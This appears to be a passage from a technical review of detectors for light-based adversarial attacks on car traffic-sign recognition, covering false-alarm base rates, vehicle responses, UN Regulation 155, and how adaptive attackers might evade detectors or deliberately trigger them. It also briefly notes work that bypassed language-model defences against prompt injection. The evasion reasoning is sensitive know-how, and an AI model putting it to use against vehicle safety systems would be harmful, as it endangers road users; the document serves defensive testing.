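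Kühr and colleagues ran their static tests at distances of 5 to 20 m, all shorter than the comfortable stopping distance at 50 km/h. A more useful test would report how far from the sign the alarm came, along with the usual rates.

### When almost every sign is genuine

False alarms can far outnumber real ones even with a good detector, because attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of all encounters involve an attack, and the detector has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

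$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one in a million encounters with a sign is an attack. A driver who passes 50 signs a day would meet one attack in about 55 years. The speckle detector has a daytime detection rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, so about one in 28,000 of its alarms would be real. The colour-histogram detector detects 79% of attacks on the stop sign and gave two false alarms in 27,000 frames, so about one in 95 of its alarms would be real.

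The attack rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often such attacks happen. The calculation also treats per-frame rates as per-encounter rates. If attacks were a hundred times as common, about half of the colour-histogram detector's alarms would be real, but still only about one in 280 of the speckle detector's.

The colour-histogram detector's large advantage also depends on counting frames rather than videos. If its false positive rate is one encounter in 30, as the count by video could suggest, only about one alarm in 42,000 would be real, which is slightly worse than for the speckle detector. Voting would probably remove an isolated false alarm, but even 30 videos without an alarm could not rule out a false positive rate of nearly 10%.

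As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no alarm in $n$ independent encounters, its false positive rate is probably below $3/n$. To show a rate below one in a million, a team would need three million encounters without a false alarm. A university team cannot drive that far, but a manufacturer could run the detector silently in cars already on the road and record what it flags.

The rarity of attacks also affects where to set a detector's threshold. Zimmer and colleagues describe their thresholds as optimal for the equal error rate, where the share of attacks missed equals the share of benign images falsely flagged. (Their published rates for the moving car, 25.3% missed and 3.4% falsely flagged, are not close to equal.) The equal error rate is a reasonable way to compare detectors but a poor setting for a car. If attacks are one in a million, a small cut in the false positive rate prevents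 far more false alarms than it adds missed attacks.

Reports from other cars could help separate real alarms from false ones. A single speckle alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.96 divided by 0.027, or about 36. Four independent alarms at the same sign would raise the odds from one in a million to better than even. But alarms at one sign are seldom independent, because rust that sets off the detector in one car will set it off in the next. The sign's history is more informative than the number of alarms. If a sign causes no alarms for a month and then one night sets off the detector in every passing car, it is worth investigating.

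### What a car can do after an alarm

With this many false alarms, a response has to be nearly harmless when the alarm is wrong. A response makes sense if, averaged over real and false alarms, it prevents more harm than it causes. If one alarm in 95 is real, the response must prevent more than 94 times as much harm in a real attack as it causes in a false alarm, and if one in 28,000 is real, about 28,000 times as much.

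Hard braking is too dangerous to pass this test with most of the detectors as published. Easing off the accelerator is much less dangerous. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the comfortable stopping distance from 32 to about 21 m and lets the camera capture more frames of the sign. If the sign could show either of two speed limits, the car could keep to the lower one until the next sign, as long as the difference is too small to surprise the drivers behind.

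Alerting the driver suits infrared attacks particularly well, because the driver sees the sign without the attacker's light. Sato and colleagues note that cars generally do not show the driver the camera's image, so the driver has no other way to notice the attack. The car could alert the driver to check the next sign. But at 50 km/h, a driver who gets the alert 20 m from the sign has only 1.4 seconds to look, understand and act. Driverless taxis have no driver to alert, and a driver who gets a false alert every day will soon ignore the alerts.

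An up-to-date map can supply the missing reading. It would easily expose one common error in the rotating-LED tests, where Kühr and colleagues' classifiers most often misread the stop sign as "no vehicles", which closes a road to all traffic. If the map shows an open main road, that reading is probably wrong. But orange signs are likely to set off the speckle detector at roadworks, so the car would often have to use the map where it is least reliable.

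A second camera helps most if it has an infrared filter, because a different sensor alone gives little protection. Zimmer and colleagues photographed ten of their film patterns using a second camera with an OnSemi sensor, and nine still produced the intended false speed limit.

### How production cars remember signs

Another response is to rely on an earlier reading of the sign, and some cars can already do part of this. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) used printed attack patterns to test sign recognition in four production car models. Three of the four still had a sign in memory 60 seconds after the researchers hid it, and cleared it only once the car passed the sign's position. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

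A sign is much harder to hide from a car that keeps its first correct reading in memory, because the attack has to succeed in every frame. If an attack hides the sign in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the other frames, it hides the sign in all $n$ frames with probability $p^n$. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames therefore succeeds in only about 12% of encounters with 20 frames.

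The effect reverses for attacks that create a false sign, because one false reading can be enough. The chance of at least one false reading in $n$ frames is $1-(1-p)^n$, so an attack that works in only 10% of frames would succeed in about 88% of encounters with 20 frames. In the researchers' model, the gap between the two kinds of attack can exceed 93 percentage points at the same success rate per frame. Real frames are not independent, so the actual gap depends on the attack. Still, the usual attack success rate is clearly a poor predictor of what a car with memory would do.

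In the tests on real cars, 28 of the 30 attack combinations failed, but one attack worked every time against one function of one car. The results are reassuring about printed patterns but are weak evidence about infrared light, because none of the attacks used light. The tests also took place on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, about 25 times as bright as the daytime laser and film tests, so they do not show how these cars would behave at night.

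Memory should help a little against the rotating-LED attack, because a car would keep the late but correct reading that many models made at 5 m. It should help more if the attacker switches the LEDs on only after the car has read the sign correctly.

An attack that makes the classifier mistake one sign for another both hides the true sign and creates a false one. Remembering earlier readings could therefore help either the attacker or the car, depending on which reading the software stores first and whether a later one can replace it. If the light is already on when the sign comes into view, the car may store the false reading and keep it even after the classifier reads the sign correctly.

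A detector could reduce this risk by controlling what enters the memory. The software would store a reading only if the detector had not flagged the frames it came from, and would mark flagged readings as provisional. If an unflagged frame then produced a different reading, that reading would replace the provisional one. A false alarm would usually cause only a short delay, so this is one of the least disruptive responses. No team has tested the combination, and if the detector missed an attack, the software would still store the false reading.

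When an attack covers the whole approach to a sign, a record of the signs seen on earlier journeys would help. A car that has passed the same stop sign a hundred times could treat a speed limit there as suspicious. Keeping such a record amounts to the car building its own map. The researchers found no clear evidence that manufacturers combine camera readings with map data, so this may need new software.

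### What vehicle security rules ask for

Vehicle security rules require manufacturers to look for attacks but set no standard for how well a detector must perform. The main one is *UN Regulation No. 155*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025). Authorities in countries that apply it may approve a new type of vehicle only if the manufacturer meets the regulation's cybersecurity requirements.

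The manufacturer must assess the risks to the vehicle, take proportionate measures against them and test those measures before approval. The vehicle must have measures to detect and prevent attacks and supply data for investigating them. The manufacturer continues monitoring once the cars are on the road, and at least once a year it must report its findings and confirm that its protections still work. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle.

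Whether light on a traffic sign counts as a cyberattack under these rules is debatable. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the attacker's light never touches the car's computers or networks. But its list of threats includes "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", and a camera is a sensor. That entry fits only loosely, because it appears under a heading about the car's connectivity. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, however, and the published attacks give them good reason to include this one.

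The regulation sets no minimum true positive rate or maximum false positive rate. Approval authorities must tell one another what minimum performance levels they apply, so an authority could set these limits for a sign detector. Without such limits, a manufacturer could argue that an infrared filter, a detector or a map is a proportionate measure, and the authority would have to judge the evidence.

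The engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to organise this work. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, states that the regulation's requirements closely match the standard's. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by VicOne, a company that sells vehicle security services, a management system built on the standard covers risk management, suppliers, monitoring and incident response. The guide also advises manufacturers to analyse the threats to each vehicle type and update the analysis as new weaknesses are discovered. For a camera bought from a supplier, the analysis should include asking whether it has an infrared filter.

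A detector that raises many false alarms could still be used for the monitoring duty, which does not involve steering or braking. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union requires manufacturers to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers. With consent, a car could save flagged images, and software that compares reports from many cars could decide which ones show attacks. If a million cars each passed 50 signs a day, the assumed attack rate would produce about 50 attacks a day. At their published rates, the speckle detector would add about 1.3 million false alarms a day and the colour-histogram detector about 3,700. A manufacturer could examine 3,700 images a day by hand, but 1.3 million would need automatic sorting first.

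## Attackers who know the detector

The published detection rates for the three infrared detectors come from attackers who tried only to fool the sign-recognition software. Once manufacturers install a detector, attackers have a reason to get past it as well. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to pass it. How well that works depends partly on what the attacker can learn:

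- **No knowledge:** the attacker builds the attack as if the car had no detector.
- **Query access:** the attacker can show the system an image or a lit sign and observe the answer, but cannot see how the system arrives at it.
- **Full knowledge:** the attacker has the code, the thresholds and the weights of any neural network.

Zimmer and colleagues point out that a car's owner can watch the dashboard to see how the car reads an altered sign. If the dashboard also shows the detector's alarms, the owner can use them to test ways of evading the detector. A car that only records its alarms reveals less to the owner.

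Secrecy is weak protection, however. All three teams have published how their detectors work, and anyone can download the code of the shape-count detector, so an attacker could build a copy. Even an inexact copy may be enough. In simulations by Zimmer and colleagues, patterns computed for one classifier also fooled classifiers of other designs in 56 to 77% of cases. Nobody has measured whether patterns that evade one detector evade a differently tuned one as easily, but it is prudent to assume that attackers know exactly how the detector works.

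### No adaptive tests of the infrared detectors

None of the three infrared teams reports how its detector performs against an attack designed to evade it. All their published rates are for an attacker with no knowledge of the detector.

Sato and colleagues set aside existing patch detectors because adaptive attackers can generally defeat defences that have no mathematical guarantee. They tested PatchCleanser, which has one, but it failed on traffic signs. They then proposed the speckle detector, which has no guarantee, so their objection to the earlier detectors applies to it too.

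### The assumption behind each detector

The evasions discussed here are inferences from how the detectors work and from measurements that the teams made for other purposes.

The colour-histogram detector relies on the attacker's light saturating the sensor and having a known tint. The attacker can do little about the tint but can dim the light. Dimming would reduce contrast, and at night the camera may partly undo it by lengthening its exposure until the light saturates the sensor again. Kühr and colleagues did not test dimmer infrared LEDs, but they ran the visible version of their spinning arm at three brightness levels. The blue, cyan and magenta discs succeeded in every frame at all three. This suggests that an attacker could dim the light somewhat and still succeed, although the paper does not report which levels saturated the sensor. An attacker might not need to dim the light, since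 the detector already misses almost half of the images with the 20 cm disc.

The speckle detector relies on the visible grain of laser light. An attacker can avoid the grain by using a lamp, but at shorter range. The film-projection lamp stood only 2 m from the sign, while the laser worked from up to 25 m. A stronger laser that saturates the sensor also removes the grain. As described earlier, this takes more power but apparently doesn't make the attack less successful.

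The shape-count detector assumes that an attack adds many separate segments. Zimmer and colleagues measured how well simpler patterns work, though they were studying the attack and not the detector. In simulations at 2000 lux, the pattern needed at least 96 of the 256 squares to make the software read one speed limit as another in more than 90% of cases. With 32 squares, the software read the sign as some other sign in about 90% of cases.

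To avoid detection, an attacker would have to join squares together or make them larger as well as use fewer of them, because even 32 squares placed at random form about 25 separate shapes. Doubling the width of the squares lowered the average success of one targeted attack from 88.4% to 75.5%. The detector should therefore make it harder for an attacker to have a sign misread as a particular other sign, but an attacker who accepts any misreading has more freedom to adjust the squares.

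Including the detector in the search for a pattern would slow the attacker down. Zimmer and colleagues allowed 2,500 queries per pattern, which would take about 58 hours on an ordinary processor at the earlier estimate of 83 seconds per segmentation. That is tolerable for a search the attacker runs once, and a graphics processor would shorten it considerably.

An attacker can also avoid both the speckle and shape-count detectors by hiding the sign from the first network, which leaves the detectors no crop to examine. The difficulty depends on that network. When Sato and colleagues designed a laser spot to hide a stop sign from a network trained on traffic signs, it hid the sign from a general-purpose network in only 20% of cases. A spot designed for the general-purpose network hid the sign from both networks every time.

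An attacker would need little effort to avoid the consistency checks. A steady light produces few changes for checks over time to detect, and light on a real sign leaves the sign's position, size and movement normal.

Combining detectors would limit the attacker's choices. For example, a laser strong enough to hide its grain may produce the halo that the colour-histogram detector detects. But light that does not saturate, has no laser grain and adds few shapes should trigger none of the three infrared detectors. Such light might also fool the classifier less reliably, so the combination needs testing. Comparing the tint of different parts of the same sign, as suggested earlier, could help close this gap.

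### Detectors tested against an adaptive attacker

PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves as its label implies, has the most detailed published results. Man and colleagues simulated an attacker with full knowledge who wants the software to label a car as a person. A program searched for a change $\Delta$ to the video that keeps the following sum small:

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert + \mu_1 L_{\text{label}} + \mu_2 L_{\text{detector}}$$

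The first term measures the size of the change. The second is large while the software still recognises the car, and the third is large while PercepGuard still classifies the movement as a car's. The weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ set the importance of each goal. With $\mu_2 = 0$, the attacker ignores the detector. The table shows the results for square patches on images 416 pixels wide.

| Patch width | Attacker | Objects mislabelled | Mislabelled objects flagged | Mislabelled and not flagged |
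|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | Ignores detector | 83.5% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| 20 pixels | Adaptive | 73.3% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 pixels | Ignores detector | 89.4% | 100% | 0% |
| 40 pixels | Adaptive | 80.5% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 pixels | Ignores detector | 92.9% | 100% | 0% |
| 60 pixels | Adaptive | 87.6% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

Pursuing both goals made the attack weaker at mislabelling. With the two larger patches, the attacker still gained overall because far more attacks went unnoticed. The figure in the last column matters most to the car's owner, and the infrared papers do not report it.

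The team then simulated a projector that could alter more than half of the image. PercepGuard flagged only 42% of these attacks. About 51% of the objects were mislabelled without an alarm according to the paper's formula, but its table gives 62.7%. A version of PercepGuard that also received the speeds of the car and the object flagged 97%, but that test used video from a driving simulator instead of real roads.

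The adaptive patches worked less well on real screens and projectors than in simulation. They caused mislabelling in 45.5% of cases on a screen and 20% with a projector, and PercepGuard detected all of these attacks. The team explains that the physical patches made the boxes around the object jump about more than in simulation. However, these patches were equivalent to the 20-pixel ones, which almost never escaped detection in simulation either, so the physical test reveals little about a better-equipped attacker.

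Nassi and colleagues tested GhostBusters, their committee of networks for detecting phantoms, with eight standard attacks that use full knowledge of the networks. Under attack, the committee remained more accurate than its individual networks. These attacks altered pixel values directly. An attacker with a real projector would have to produce the same changes on a wall while the car moves, which should be harder. The test did not cover infrared light on a real sign.

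The evidence for two other detectors is less relevant to traffic signs. *VOGUES* reports that adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger, but its detector relies on objects with moving parts. Han and colleagues analysed adaptive attacks on VisionGuard, which monitors the car's movement, and concluded that its settings are reliable in various scenarios. They assume that the attacker knows every detail of the recognition networks but cannot tamper with the satellite positioning and motion sensors.

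### The record of earlier detectors

Researchers who specialise in attacking defences have usually defeated them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. They got past all ten, mostly by searching for images that would fool the detector as well as the classifier, as in the PercepGuard test.

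Designers of later defences often tested them against adaptive attacks, but not always well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. A designer's failure to break a defence is therefore only modest evidence that it works.

The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences against attempts to make language models ignore their rules or follow hidden instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. Because text is very different from light on a sign, this result is stronger evidence for the need for adaptive testing than for any prediction about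 infrared detectors.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a very good detector could serve as the basis for a very good classifier. Suppose a system handles every change to an image up to a size $\varepsilon$, either by flagging the image or by labelling it correctly, and it never flags a clean image. Someone could then build a classifier that withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$ without flagging anything:

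1. Take the possibly altered image and search all images within a distance of $\varepsilon/2$ for one that the detector passes.
2. Report the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean original lies within $\varepsilon/2$. Any image it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, so its label must be correct. The search would be far too slow to be practical. But researchers have found robust classifiers very hard to build, so a claim of near-perfect detection deserves suspicion.

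This proof does not carry over directly to light, because it relies on changes that can go in both directions and a lamp can only add light. Suppose the attacker adds light $a$ to the original. To recover the original, the search has to subtract light, and it may subtract a different amount $b$. The resulting image differs from the original by $a-b$, which is negative wherever $b$ is larger than $a$. A detector that handles all added light may not handle such an image. The theorem therefore does not rule out that detecting attack light is much easier than building a robust classifier.

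### Do physical limits protect the detector?

Most of the attacks in this record could change every pixel or character freely. An attacker with a lamp can't, which is the basis for a more hopeful argument:

1. Light can only add to what the camera records.
2. The sensor sets the tint of infrared light, so the attacker cannot choose it.
3. The attacker cannot predict exactly how the light will look to a passing car.
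4. Removing the trace that a detector looks for weakens the attack.

If all four are true, evading a detector should be difficult. The claim that light only adds is nearly always true of the raw measurement at each pixel. It is less reliable for the finished image, because a strong light can make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens everything else. An attacker could use this to dim a whole sign but not to darken one chosen letter.

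Kühr and colleagues also acknowledge that an infrared attacker mainly controls the pattern's shape and has little control over its colour. An attacker using visible light doesn't have this limit, so the argument from physical limits is weakest for the attacks that an infrared filter lets through and software would have to detect.

There is good evidence that attackers cannot predict the image precisely. Sato and colleagues recorded how often the real laser spot produced the same wrong label as their simulation. Indoors, on the camera they had used to build the simulation, the labels matched in 92.5% of cases on average. On two other cameras, the labels never matched for the speed limit sign. From a moving car at night, the labels matched in 0 to 31% of the speed-limit frames.

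The attack still succeeded in nearly all of these tests, because any wrong label counted as a success. Poor predictions matter more to an adaptive attacker, who may have to make the light strong enough to fool the classifier but weak enough to pass the detector. The attacker can measure the result with the same model of camera, but can't control the weather, other cars' headlamps or the camera's exposure.

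Projector power also limits attackers, at least for visible projections. Man and colleagues estimate that the light needed grows with the size of the change in pixel values, the surrounding light and the square of the distance. At 30 lux, their 300-lumen projector could change pixel values by a tenth of their range from 2 m away. Evading PercepGuard typically takes a change of the full range. For that change from 3 m at night, the rule gives about 6,800 lumens, close to the team's own estimate of 9,000. A 9,000-lumen projector costs about 13,000 US dollars. In daylight of 40,000 lux, the rule gives about nine million lumens, far above the team's estimate of 75,000.

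The weak point of the argument is the claim that removing the trace weakens the attack. A detector benefits from physical limits only if the feature it looks for is also what fools the classifier. This is partly true for the shape-count detector, since simpler patterns were worse at making the classifier report a wrong sign of the attacker's choice, but it looks doubtful for the other two. The standard laser attack succeeded without saturating the sensor, so saturation is not essential to fooling a classifier. Fine grain is probably not essential either, because much of it averages out in the small images those classifiers used.

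An attacker with few options may therefore still be able to fool a model and evade the detector. The laser attack has only four adjustable settings (the spot's size, power, horizontal position and vertical position), but these were enough to fool every tested model indoors. No one yet knows how many of the successful combinations would also pass a detector, but researchers could find out.

### How to measure the attacker's room

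An adaptive test would search for light that causes a misreading and avoids an alarm at the same time. The detectors all calculate a number before they make a decision, such as the count of segments or the share of fine detail. If $d$ is that number and $\tau$ is the threshold for an alarm, the test can look for light that minimises

$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\max(0,\, d-\tau)$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer and $\lambda$ sets the importance of avoiding an alarm. The second term is zero once the detector passes the image. The search needs only the outputs of the classifier and the detector, so it works even though counting segments is not a smooth function.

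1. Choose the detector's threshold on separate images and then leave it unchanged.
2. Measure how the light looks to the camera at different strengths, distances and levels of surrounding light.
3. Run the search on simulated images for several values of $\lambda$, with $\lambda = 0$ as the comparison.
4. Recreate the most successful results with real light and record complete approaches to the sign.
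5. Report the share of frames that the software misreads without an alarm, along with the false positive rate on ordinary signs.

The following invented figures show why the test should cover several strengths of light.

| Strength of the light | Frames misread | Misread frames flagged | Misread and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Three quarters | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Half | 60% | 10% | 54% |
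| One quarter | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Testing the attack only at full strength would suggest that the detector stops nearly all attacks. At half strength, the attack causes misreadings in fewer frames but does the most damage. If detection instead stayed near 90% until the misreadings stopped, the physical argument would hold for that detector.

The laser has only four settings, which also helps the defender. With 20 values for each, there are 160,000 combinations, few enough to simulate them all. If none of them both fooled the classifier and passed the detector, that would be strong evidence that this attack cannot evade the detector on this camera. The film-projection attack allows $2^{256}$ patterns, too many to test, so a search could find an evasion but could not rule one out.

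### Light that sets off the alarm

An attacker can also make a working sign useless by shining light that triggers the detector's alarm, even if it doesn't fool the classifier. None of the three infrared teams tested this, but several features of the detectors suggest it would be easier than a normal attack.

The colour-histogram detector searches the whole frame, so a bright infrared or magenta lamp beside the road could set it off without lighting a sign. The speckle detector requires light on the sign, but perhaps not much. Sato and colleagues found that 2.4 milliwatts of laser light measurably changed the image indoors, whereas their static outdoor attacks used 45 to 226 milliwatts. It is unknown whether such a weak trace would trigger the detector. A busy pattern is enough to set off the shape-count detector, and the attacker need not place it where it would fool the classifier, so even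 stickers might work. A flickering lamp could set off a check that compares frames, and a projector that makes a real sign look like a picture on a wall could mislead GhostBusters.

The harm an attacker can do by triggering the detector depends on how the car responds. If the software discards every flagged reading, the attacker can make the car miss a stop sign. Treating a flagged sign as present but uncertain would limit the damage, though the attacker could still slow traffic or trigger so many alerts that drivers ignore them.

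A lower threshold makes a detector harder to evade but easier to set off, so no setting protects fully against both. An attacker can also blind a camera with a strong light, even if the car has no detector, but Zimmer and colleagues note that this requires aiming at the camera of a moving car in real time. A lamp that sets off a whole-frame detector could simply stand by the road and affect every passing car that has the detector. However, many cars would then report alarms at the same place, which could lead investigators to the lamp.

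An infrared filter protects against false alarms from infrared light, but a magenta lamp can still cause them. A manufacturer would do better to leave the colour-histogram detector switched off on a filtered camera, unless tests show that it catches enough visible-light attacks to justify this risk.
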